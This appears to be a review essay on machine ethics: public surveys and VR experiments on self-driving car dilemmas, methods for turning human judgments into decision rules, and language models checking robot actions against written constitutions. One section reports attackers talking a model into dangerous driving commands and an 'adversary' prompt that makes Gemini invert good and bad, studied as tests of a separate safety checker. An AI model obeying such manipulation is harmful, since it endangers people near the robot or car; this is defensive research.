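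That argument is strongest if dilemmas are very rare, because the law would then save almost nobody and even a short delay could outweigh that benefit. Buyers would then also have little reason to care about dilemmas, but Bonnefon and colleagues expect them to care anyway, because such cases are vivid and would get a lot of publicity. The surveys probably exaggerate the effect, since they described the sacrifice immediately before asking about a purchase, and a real buyer would also be thinking about the price. The researchers warn that the gap reflects opinion at the start of a new debate and may not last.

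Later experiments replaced certain death with risk. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (2025), a review of 29 papers, describes four experiments by De Melo and colleagues in which people programmed a car either to hit a wall, endangering its driver, or to drive on towards five pedestrians. They protected the pedestrians more often when the risk to the driver was low, when the risk to the pedestrians was high, or when they had learned that other drivers had made the same choice. People seem more willing to accept a risk they believe others share, which gives some hope of resolving the social dilemma without a law.

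In an experiment by Frison and colleagues, covered in the same review, drivers facing certain death refused to kill others in slightly more than half of the scenarios. When children were at risk, only 18.8% would save themselves. These responses seem more generous than the purchase figures, but participants did not actually risk their lives, whereas people could at least act on a stated refusal to buy a car.

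### Do people hold machines to different norms?

These experiments mostly ask participants what a car should do, but people may not want the same from a human driver. The psychologist Bertram Malle and several colleagues have compared the two. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) summarises two of these comparisons, published in 2015 and 2016. Participants generally favoured human drivers who minimised deaths, but they expected automated cars to do so under all circumstances. This suggests that people see saving the greater number as close to a duty for a machine, while allowing a human more latitude.

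Other results point to a smaller difference. *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (Rhim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people judged human drivers and automated cars similarly. Bonnefon and colleagues' fifth survey, with 376 people, may explain part of the disagreement. Participants found self-sacrifice about equally moral whether a driver or an algorithm chose it (the median was 70), but they were more willing to have the law require it of algorithms. This is a little odd, because the person in the car dies in both cases.

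People may also prefer that a machine not make the choice at all, as Bigman and Gray report from their earlier research. This is compatible with Malle's findings, because someone can think that cars should not decide who dies and still want them to hit as few people as possible if they do decide.

Handing over the decision may also be a relief. In a virtual-reality experiment by Benvegnù and colleagues, people found dilemmas more unpleasant and felt more responsible when driving than when riding as passengers in a self-driving car. In ordinary traffic, though, they disliked being passengers.

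### Drawings and animations

The Moral Machine used simple drawings, which leave out speed, distance and movement. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters by showing schematic drawings of traffic scenes to 103 people and animated versions to 101 others, with a short text in both cases. Each scene had a dangerous version, such as one with failed brakes, and a less dangerous one. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how relevant various considerations were to what the car should do, rather than choosing a victim.

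In the less dangerous scenes, people who saw animations gave less weight to preserving the car (about 3.1 instead of 3.8) and slightly more to physical harm (3.77 instead of 3.58). In the dangerous scenes, they gave more weight to a pedestrian's responsibility for the situation (3.55 instead of 3.12). Gros and colleagues interpret the results as a shift towards utilitarianism. The figures for the car and physical harm fit that reading, but the one for responsibility does not, because a utilitarian has no direct reason to care whose fault a crash is. Ratings for the victim's social status also rose, and minimising harm does not obviously require that.

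Part of the shift may come from how dangerous people thought the scenes were. Half of the animation group recognised the less dangerous scenes as such, compared with 60% of those who saw drawings. If animation makes a pedestrian seem closer to being hit, viewers will worry less about damage to the car, even if their values are the same. The animations also differed from the drawings in colour, depth and detail, and the two groups, mostly students, took part about a year apart, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of movement.

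### Headsets and steering wheels

Virtual reality lets participants see a dilemma and usually requires them to act in it. The clearest differences from text experiments come from the old trolley cases. The table gives the share of people who sacrificed one person to save several, or who endorsed doing so in a text version, in separate experiments by Patil, Francis and Maćkiewicz and their colleagues.

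| Experiment | Case | Text | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil, 2014 | Diverting a trolley | 76% | 95% |
| Francis, 2016, first study | Pushing a man off a footbridge | 20% | 70% |
| Francis, 2016, second study | Pushing a man off a footbridge | 10% | 63% |
| Maćkiewicz, 2023 | Pushing a woman off a footbridge | 18% | 53% |

In their second footbridge study, reported in *Virtual Morality*, Francis and colleagues also asked readers whether they would push the man themselves. Again only 10% said yes. So the difference between calling an act permissible and being willing to do it does not fully explain the gap.

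Francis and colleagues thought that seeing the victims made the deaths weigh more heavily than the act of pushing. Maćkiewicz and colleagues tested this by making the sights and sounds of the deaths more prominent, but it made no significant difference. They did confirm the gap, using a changed scene and new text. The gap is well replicated, but nobody has explained it convincingly.

People may push because the simulation seems to invite it. The philosopher Erick Ramirez points out that in Francis's version a voice told participants that they could push the man. Patil's participants looked down on the rails from mid-air and went through eight dilemmas in quick succession, much as in a video game. If Ramirez is right, a headset does not necessarily bring researchers closer to what people would do on a real bridge. Other comparisons have too few participants. In a 2011 pilot with 36 laboratory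 participants, which *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* includes in its summary table, 89% chose to save the larger group in an immersive room and 67% at a desktop screen, a difference that two or three people could account for.

*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) found, by contrast, that format made little difference to people's choices in traffic dilemmas. It compared text with rendered scenes, desktop screens with headsets, and slow decisions with fast ones, in two studies with 85 and 93 participants. In all conditions, people spared children about 90% of the time, the elderly about 10%, and women and girls about 60%. The exception was that participants in the second study valued the elderly more highly in rendered scenes than in text. The researchers plausibly suggest that context can change people's answers in the footbridge case because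 a rule against killing conflicts with saving more lives. Most traffic dilemmas only ask people to compare victims, and people seem to have those preferences already.

Faulhaber and colleagues put 189 people, with an average age of 24, in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Characters appeared out of the fog, and the driver had four seconds to pick a lane with the arrow keys and could not brake. When the choice was between one person and two, only 7 of the 189 hit the larger group, and the same number did so when it was one against six. Drivers spared younger characters, even when a kneeling adult was no taller than the child. They were not much more reluctant to hit one person to save a group on the road when that person stood on a pavement.

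In the last scenario, drivers had to choose between hitting a group of people and driving off a cliff. About half consistently drove off the cliff even for the smallest groups, and the overall pattern of choices best fitted a switch to self-sacrifice at five people. Some participants said afterwards that the car, at 36 kilometres an hour, was too slow to kill anyone. For them the choice was between their own certain death and other people's injuries, so the experiment may understate how many would give their lives to save others.

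The results of Faulhaber and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that people act as utilitarians. Drivers steered towards one person instead of six, but Foot also thought her tram driver should steer towards the smaller group, and she was arguing against utilitarians. The drivers' preference for saving children fits utilitarianism only with a further assumption, such as counting years of life instead of lives. The drivers were also choosing for themselves, and someone who prefers to save six people may not want the manufacturer to make that decision.

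Short deadlines can also keep people from acting on their preferences. In a driving simulator, Samuel and colleagues gave people two seconds to steer away from five pedestrians towards one. Only 43% did so, far fewer than in most trolley experiments. But when the other lane was empty in a second version, 37.5% still failed to avoid the five. Nobody prefers killing five people to killing none, so the two-second test measured driving skill at least as much as morality. If about 62.5% of drivers could react in time, the 43% who saved the five would be roughly seven in ten of those able to choose.

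### Ordinary driving

A few researchers have studied everyday behaviour on the road rather than fatal crashes. *Morality on the road* (2025) tests the agent, deed and consequences model. According to this model, people judge conduct by combining the person's character and intentions, whether the act follows the rules, and its consequences. The 274 participants all had at least a master's degree in philosophy. Each read two short stories about human drivers and rated how acceptable the driver's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

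In one story, a caring or abusive parent driving a child to school comes to a yellow light and either stops or speeds up. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. Across both stories, following the rules raised ratings by 2.7 points, a good character by about 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.1. However, the second story, about taking a cat to the vet, hardly worked, and the results for the school run alone look different.

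| | Speeds up | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive parent | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Caring parent | 4.6 | 7.8 |

Here character made almost as much difference as stopping at the light. A caring parent who sped up was judged about as favourably as an abusive one who stopped. Philosophers who leaned towards duties, outcomes or virtues did not differ significantly in how they weighed the three elements. The authors see this as a promising sign of agreement. But only 37 participants leaned towards duties, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

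Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with other formats in *Goodness behind a wheel*. One study gave 457 ethicists either text or video clips, and another showed lay participants immersive 360-degree scenes. The driver's character had a strong and consistent effect in both studies, whereas the effects of following rules and avoiding a collision were less reliable. The format also affected the results, but not always in the same direction. Some formats may convey a driver's character better and others a broken rule, so changing the format could alter which facts people notice as well as how they weigh them.

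Unlike in the crash surveys, participants in these studies rate what a driver has already done, knowing how it ended, while a car must act on risks. A person who drives through a yellow light and hits nobody may have taken the same risk as one who causes an accident. It is also unclear how the largest effect in the newer studies would apply to machines. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car's driving style, such as how sharply it accelerates and brakes, could take the place of character. That might work for impatience, but the parent in the story was rated lower for being abusive, which has no equivalent in how a car accelerates or brakes.

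## Turning human judgments into a decision procedure

Survey respondents judge particular scenes, often within a few seconds, but a machine will meet scenes that nobody has judged and must choose one action even where people disagreed. Some researchers derive a working rule by generalising from experts' verdicts, and others by fitting statistical models to the choices of large numbers of people. Another approach gives each moral theory some influence over the machine's decisions instead of choosing one theory.

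### A principle from a handful of cases

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson started with medicine. MedEthEx, their program for advising nurses about patients who refuse treatment, handled three duties that could conflict in 18 combinations. According to Anderson, Anderson and Armen, it needed only four training cases to learn a principle that covered the others. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to any field in which ethicists can agree on some cases.

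An ethicist scores each action on each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The software subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. Suppose a robot that brings a patient her medicine can either report a refused dose to a nurse or accept the refusal. In the invented scores below, the first number in each pair is for preventing harm and the second is for respecting the patient's choice.

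| Refused dose | Report | Accept | Experts prefer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart medicine | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | Report | (2, −2) |
| Mild painkiller | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | Accept | (0, 2) |

GenEth looks for a rule that accepts these two differences and rejects their opposites, (−2, 2) and (0, −2). It uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules instead of numerical weights. The first rule is so lax that any action counts as preferable to any other. The software then raises the minimum difference for each duty until the rule rejects both opposites. If this also shuts out one of the original cases, it adds a clause to let that case back in. Here it would end with

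X is preferable to Y if harm ≥ 1, or if harm ≥ −1 and choice ≥ −1

where "harm" and "choice" stand for X's score on that duty minus Y's. The robot reports the missed heart medicine and accepts the refusal of the painkiller.

A nurse who disagrees with a decision can trace it to a clause, and then to the case behind that clause. The software also detects when two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. The ethicists must then find what distinguishes the cases, which may be a duty they left out or a difference their scale was too coarse to record.

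Anderson and Anderson's worked example is a car that can take over from its driver. They entered six cases. For instance, the car should take over if the driver is about to hit someone and has not braked, but not if he is speeding to a hospital with a passenger. The principle learned from these cases has five clauses. One makes an action preferable if it better keeps the car in its lane, and another if it better prevents imminent harm to people.

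If a person is in the car's lane and the next lane is empty, swerving satisfies the clause about harm and staying on course satisfies the clause about lanes, so the principle ranks each action above the other. None of the six cases set lane-keeping against harm, so they did not lead the software to tighten either clause. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the principle, and one more would fix this fault, but somebody has to notice which case is missing.

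They tested principles from four fields by putting 28 questions to five ethicists, who agreed with the software in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Without him, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, so the test mainly shows that other ethicists shared the trainer's verdicts. The most contested field concerned whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment.

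Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. A robot that delivers medicine can follow this rule by calling a nurse, but a car that can no longer stop has no such alternative.

### One model for each voter

Crowds disagree more than five ethicists do, so the second approach needs a way to represent each person's view and a way to combine them. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, worked on the first part with data from the Moral Machine. They describe an outcome by the features of the characters it spares, such as how many are young, female or doctors. A person's "moral principles" are a weight for each feature, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the weights. If U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course, then

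P(the person chooses to swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−U)

With U = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and with U = 1 the person swerves 73% of the time.

A player's 13 answers are too few to determine 18 weights. Kim and colleagues therefore assumed that people in a group, such as a country, have weights scattered around a group average, and that some weights are correlated. Someone who strongly favours infants, for example, will probably favour pregnant women too. They fitted the model to people's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. Its predictions were better than those of versions that left out either the group or the differences between individuals. In a sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer over choices that were close to even under the model, which suggests that it captures something about how hard a choice feels.

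The method disadvantages anyone with unusual views, because a model with only eight of her answers pulls her weights towards the group average. That may improve predictions overall, but the disadvantage matters more if the model will vote on her behalf.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed such a vote. Their system has four steps:

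1. Collect choices between pairs of outcomes. They used 18.3 million from 1.3 million Moral Machine players.
2. Fit a separate set of 23 weights, β, to each player's choices. The probability that a player prefers outcome x to outcome z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. Average the weights of all the players.
4. In an emergency, score each available outcome with the average weights and take the highest.

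The fourth step takes the car almost no time. Noothigattu and colleagues call it voting because of a theorem about voting methods that treat all voters alike and all options alike, and never make an option lose because it gained support. Under their model, the option with the highest score is among the winners of every such method, so engineers need not choose between them. Noothigattu and colleagues would use the result only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law has not settled what to do.

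However, the theorem applies to the averaged model, not to the separate voters. Suppose two voters each favour outcome A by a score difference of 1, and a third favours B by 4. A poll of their models would give A about 56% of the vote, since Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(−4) is practically zero. But the average difference is (1 + 1 − 4) / 3 = −0.67, so the system chooses B.

In this model, a large weight means that a person answers consistently. The system therefore gives more influence to someone who never wavers than to someone who finds the choice hard, and it is difficult to see why the first person deserves more.

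Such reversals seem uncommon. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among sampled individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. However, the test assumes that the individual models are accurate, and each was built from about 14 answers. In simulations with only ten weights per voter and five options, 30 answers per voter identified the right winner in 84.3% of cases. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest using Kim's group distributions to address this problem.

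They also concede that the features are contentious, since the weights cover gender and profession. German law would forbid such weights, and the gender weight is especially suspect because people in Bigman and Gray's experiments used gender to break a forced tie but did not want cars to use it. They acknowledge too that the outcomes include no probabilities or degrees of injury. The system therefore cannot compare a 20% risk to three people with a 55% risk to one.

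### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), a follow-up to the voting system, suggests that such methods could be used well beyond brake failure, including for setting priorities in kidney exchange. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues had already tried something similar for kidney exchange in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Software searches for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

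Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people to name patient attributes that ought and ought not to count. Age received 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, habits such as drinking received 53 and 5, and general health received 44 and 9. The instructions used age as an example, which probably raised its total. Another 289 people then chose between eight invented patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had consumed one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission.

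One important advantage of this design over the Moral Machine's is that people were asked whether a feature should count before anyone had to choose based on it.

The researchers gave each type of patient a score p, such that

P(people choose patient i over patient j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The young, healthy, light drinker scores 1 and the same patient with cancer scores 0.236, so the model predicts that 81% of people would choose the patient without cancer. The old, heavy drinker with cancer scores 0.003. Noothigattu and colleagues object that such scores do not measure the value of a transplant. If 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, the young patient's life does not necessarily have nine times the value.

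They are right, but this makes little difference to the program, which first finds the largest possible number of transplants and then uses the scores only to choose among the solutions that reach that number. Freedman and colleagues also tried weights that kept the same order but were almost equal, from 1 down to 0.993, and the simulated results hardly changed.

Over five simulated years, about 61.7% of pairs found a match whether or not the scores were used to break ties. But with the scores, patients of the most popular type found a match nearly twice as often as those of the least popular. Nearly all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. A public preference about drinking could therefore decide whether these patients get a kidney.

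Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. They would want to consider more than two ages, get expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission, and give patients, donors and surgeons a say.

### Dividing credence among theories

Ethicists can agree about a case, such as a refused painkiller, and still disagree about why. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or principle is correct, rather than about the facts. A designer can express it by giving each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) suggest taking credences from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people affected, who would then be judging theories rather than victims.

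The simplest procedure is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the value each theory gives the option, multiplied by that theory's credence and added up. Suppose theory 1 has a credence of 0.6 and gives option B one unit, while theory 2 has a credence of 0.4 and gives option A k units. Each gives the other option nothing. Then

B: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

A: 0.4 × k

The machine chooses B if k is below 1.5 and A if it is above. If both theories counted lives, k could be calculated from the facts of the case. But suppose theory 1 forbids turning a trolley because that would violate a man's rights, and theory 2 favors turning it to save a net four lives. If the violation weighs as much as one life, k is 4 and the machine turns the trolley. If it weighs as much as four lives, k is 1 and the machine leaves the trolley on course. Neither theory specifies how many lives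 the violation is worth, so the designer has to choose a number, and that choice can affect the decision more than the credences do.

Ecoffet and Lehman prefer that a theory's influence depend on its credence rather than its units. They tried two ways of doing this in small simulated worlds with trolleys. In one, called Nash voting, a separate learning agent represents each theory. Every agent has the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and the program multiplies each agent's votes by its theory's credence.

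If there is only one choice, each agent spends its whole budget on its favourite option. Theory 1 then wins by 0.6 to 0.4 even if k is a million. This behaviour also rules out compromise. One simulation offered three options: push a man in front of the trolley, divert it onto two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. The utilitarian theory preferred pushing and the deontological theory preferred doing nothing. Diverting was the obvious compromise, since the deontological theory scored it −1 and pushing −4, but apart from minor artefacts Nash voting never selected it. The number of people at risk had some effect only when agents had to spread one budget over two trolley problems, because they then saved votes in case the second was more serious.

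Variance voting prevents strategic voting because it calculates each theory's votes from its actual preferences. It divides those preferences by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the theory's values usually spread across the options. A change of units scales both figures equally, so the votes stay the same. In the simulations, variance voting did choose the compromise when the credences were close, and it responded to the number of people at risk.

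But the result now depends on what is usual. Suppose theory 1 always has one unit at stake, while theory 2 has one unit at stake in nine choices out of ten and five in the tenth. Theory 2's standard deviation is then about 0.92. In the tenth choice, the votes are

A: 0.4 × 5 / 0.92 = 2.2

B: 0.6 × 1 / 0.5 = 1.2

and A wins. If theory 2 had five units at stake every time, its standard deviation would be 2.5, its vote would fall to 0.8, and B would win. So the verdict in one emergency can depend on which other situations the designer included in training.

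Options that are not best under any moral theory can also affect the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the trolley problem, with a value of −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the deontological one. This widens the range of utilitarian values so much that the difference between one death and five becomes tiny by comparison. If utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and this is the only choice the machine faces, the machine diverts the trolley when the doomsday action is unavailable but lets the five people die when it is available.

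This would be a serious problem for a car whose planner lists hundreds of paths, many of them terrible. A programmer could delete any path that every theory rejects, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend that fix to harder cases. Arrow's theorem, a result about elections, limits any fix. A voting method without randomness must do at least one of the following: let irrelevant options change the outcome, sometimes choose an option that every theory ranks below another, or always follow the same theory.

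Ecoffet and Lehman also mention that a common scale may exist but be hard to find. If so, researchers could ask people for it or infer it from their judgments about what to do under moral uncertainty.

### Survey answers as a moral standard

Researchers mostly judge GenEth by its agreement with ethicists and the voting system by its agreement with modelled voters, so LaCroix's objection to such scores applies to both. A machine-learning benchmark is a dataset with a way of scoring performance on it. Benchmarks usually test questions that have right answers, such as whether a picture shows a cat, but a benchmark made of moral dilemmas substitutes survey answers for right answers. LaCroix worries that the industry will adopt such scores as a standard, so that a company could call its car ethical because it does well on trolley problems.

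The voting system uses people's opinions as a moral standard. Noothigattu and colleagues write that the Moral Machine's original purpose was to understand how people decide, and that their own work began when they realised its data could also be used to automate decisions. This second use assumes that a machine ought to do what people on average prefer, which the data cannot establish. According to LaCroix, Etienne argued in 2020 that the system rests on social acceptability instead of fairness or rightness, and that opinions about these dilemmas may change quickly. Since a car may stay on the road for fifteen years, it could end up acting on opinions that people no longer hold.

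One reply is that there are no moral facts for the survey to measure, so social acceptance is the closest thing to a standard. LaCroix accepts this reply from people who deny moral facts, but says that researchers often present their results as more than a measure of social acceptance. His remaining objection is mainly to how they describe the results. It would not apply to a designer who said openly that the car follows majority opinion, though she would still have to explain why it should.

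*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) considers another response, defending the machine on utilitarian grounds by reading the weights that Kim and colleagues inferred as utilities. This does not work well because classical utilitarianism adds up the welfare of everyone affected, whereas the weight for a doctor measures how readily players spared doctors, whose lives may go no better than anyone else's.

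Legitimacy offers a stronger defence. A self-driving car imposes risks on people who never bought one, and a rule that most of them accept is easier to justify to them than one an engineer prefers. Noothigattu and colleagues appeal to this idea when they propose relying on society's opinions where there are no agreed principles. But nobody agreed to the averaged weights, and the players were not told that their answers would be used to make rules. A parliament, by contrast, has to debate its rules in public, and a court may be able to strike them down.

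Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, defend a more limited role for the data. They are answering the philosopher John Harris, who compared the Moral Machine to finding out whether the world is flat by asking what people would prefer, and who complained that its creators ignored the law. Paulo and colleagues reply that the law can change, and that public preferences may properly inform the legislators who change it. They add that moral philosophers' intuitions have not proved more reliable than other people's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, for example, found no level of expertise that reduced the influence of a question's wording or order. This weakens the case for leaving everything to experts, but it does not make the public's judgments any more reliable.

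Their defence comes with conditions. Preferences may not override constitutional rights, and a majority may not vote to shift its own risks onto a minority, as could happen if a population that is 70% elderly decided whether to save the old or the young. Researchers must also avoid forced choices that misrepresent what people want, and explain whether "equal treatment" means ignoring personal features or choosing at random. The authors expect preferences to change as self-driving cars become normal, so a survey from 2023 may be out of date by 2033.

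Under these conditions, human judgments become one input among several. In the kidney study, the number of transplants took priority, and public preferences settled only what that left open. The same order would suit a car, which would consider the law and the total risk before any survey results. The survey might then have very little left to decide, and Moral Machine weights for age, gender and status would be excluded.

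The data are more useful for making laws than for controlling the car. A government can learn from them that a rule against counting lives would be unpopular, or that people in different countries see jaywalking differently. It can also see where people disagree, which an average hides.

Learned preferences can still guide a machine directly if the people consulted know the field and have a stake in the result. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that must decide which of several hundred organisations should receive each food donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. If the system sends food to the wrong place, the same people can notice and correct the next delivery.

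## Language models as a source of moral judgments for robots

The methods that learn from human judgments require someone to describe each case using a fixed set of features, such as the number of people at risk or how much a patient drinks. A general language model accepts an ordinary description instead, and a vision-language model also accepts a camera image. Some roboticists therefore want to use such a model to make the moral judgment. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall what roboticists said in 2009 about programming Isaac Asimov's laws into machines: the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" With a language model, a developer can now include the laws in a prompt as written.

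The designer can ask the model about the case the robot faces. Alternatively, a model can write a list of rules in advance, which people edit, and the robot checks each proposed action against the list. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind call such a list a robot constitution.

### How the model fits into a robot

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes how Google DeepMind's current robots divide the work between two models. Gemini Robotics ER 2, released on 30 July 2026, watches the room, talks to people and plans the task. Gemini Robotics 2 turns images and instructions into movements. A moral check fits between them:

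1. The camera image and the user's request describe the scene.
2. The planning model proposes an action, such as handing a cup to a child.
3. The same model, or a separate one, receives the image, the action and the written rules, and answers whether the action violates them.
4. If it does not, the motor model carries out the action. If it does, the robot refuses, suggests something safer or asks a human.

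In an example from Sermanet and colleagues, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged this as a violation of a rule about fire hazards and suggested turning the stove off first. The model acts as a filter, like Arkin's governor, but it can interpret English.

Sermanet and colleagues want the checking model to be a physically separate "safety brain", so that someone who tricks the planner does not automatically trick the checker. They have not built one, but they tried the check on seven driving situations in which attackers had already talked a model into a dangerous command, such as driving off a bridge. The check was correct in all seven with several of the constitutions. It was also correct in all seven when Gemini had no constitution but was told to reason first and told emphatically that the scene was real. Much of the benefit may therefore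 come simply from having a second check.

Ordinary safety systems still operate beneath the models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), for example, describes separate low-level systems for avoiding collisions. The models can also stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

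### Writing and amending a constitution

The rules start from an ordinary photograph taken by a robot or a person at home or in an office. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposes a dangerous change, such as putting a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator edits the photograph to match. Gemini then writes several situations to go with the new image, good and bad instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. One rule from the chainsaw image was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The software merges thousands of such rules into one list, adding a rule only if the list does not already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict.

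The team also made test questions from 338,265 injury cases from American emergency departments in 2023, which Gemini rewrote as scenes with safer and riskier actions. The method can derive rules from these reports too, but the robot constitutions in the experiments used only rules from images.

A language model revises a rule by inventing a case in which following it would be wrong, adding a qualification, and repeating the process. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery, so the amended law refers to minimising harm. This automates the search for exceptions, which Townsend and colleagues assigned to carers, lawyers and users. It is much faster, but the model searching for exceptions may be the same one that missed them when writing the rule. One generated rule, "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision,"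 shows why Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before use.

### What the agreement scores show

The ASIMOV benchmark compares a model's judgments of whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation with 1,140 human labels. Sermanet and colleagues tested each constitution in a normal mode and in an "adversary" mode, in which they prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution.

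| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

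Most of the headline rise from 58.6% to 84.3% comes from the adversary mode, where the comparison is uneven. Without a constitution, the model has to judge whether an instruction is undesirable, which is exactly the judgment the prompt told it to reverse. With one, it only has to judge whether the instruction breaks a rule. In normal mode the gain is about four points, and the three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, so nearly all of the performance comes from the model's own judgment.

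A written list still has the advantage that people can read and change it. This is a good reason to have a constitution, but it favours short ones. The winning constitution is as long as a short novel, and few hospital managers would check it line by line. Amending a constitution can also make it worse, as it did with Asimov's laws.

Rules also need sensible interpretation. In a live demonstration, the checker flagged cutting a banana as a violation because its constitution protected fragile items. It also flagged cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues decline to call this an error because people disagree about eating animals.

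A second version of the benchmark is closer to what a robot has to do. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested models available in September 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% when picking the most likely injury from a written scene. The top models reached only 74% when judging how an action would change the risk. Accuracy at recognising the risk was lower on video than on text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. When models were given limits on their own bodies, such as a maximum weight, and asked to point to objects they could handle, they broke the limits in 38.6 to 75% of cases. The models were weakest at interpreting images and judging the effects of actions, and a robot has to do both.

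### Moral Machine cases

Most ASIMOV questions have an answer that people agree on. To see what models do when people disagree, several researchers have given them the Moral Machine's brake-failure cases. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations of models from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025. Each received 5,000 or 10,000 generated dilemmas. Takemoto calculated the AMCE for each of the nine factors and measured the distance from the human averages:

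D = √ Σ (model's AMCE − human AMCE)²

If a model always spares the young, its AMCE for age is 1, compared with 0.49 for the human players, and that difference alone makes D at least 0.51.

Larger models came closer to people, with the distance D roughly proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large is about 21% closer, so halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained only half of the variation, and Takemoto had to rely on published estimates of the proprietary models' sizes. Models that write out their reasoning before answering also came closer, and this effect was stronger among smaller models.

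A smaller distance D between a model's preferences and the players' does not imply better moral judgment, though Takemoto treats it that way. A model with D = 0 would reproduce the players' preferences for women, fit people and people of high status, and a car in Germany could not lawfully act on those preferences.

Averages also don't show how rigid a model is. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier study by Takemoto found that models turn graded human preferences into almost deterministic ones. When choosing between old and young, people spared the old about a quarter of the time, whereas a fully deterministic model might never do so. The same survey reports that Jin and colleagues found that models agreed well with people in some languages and poorly in others. A car whose choice of victim depended on the language of its prompt would be hard to justify.

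*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that the models frequently refused to engage with the dilemmas in initial tests. Although a chatbot can reasonably refuse, a refusal is no use for controlling a car whose brakes have failed.

### Kidneys and coin flips

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked nine models to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. In 14 cases, the patients differed in age, drinking or number of dependents, and each model answered the full set 60 times.

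When only age or drinking differed, the models generally agreed with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed less about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even favoured patients with fewer of them. The researchers also reused the eight invented patients from Freedman and colleagues' kidney study. Participants in that study had put age before drinking, but many of the models put drinking first. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or habits, while people sometimes chose the older patient if the younger one's combination of drinking and illness was bad enough.

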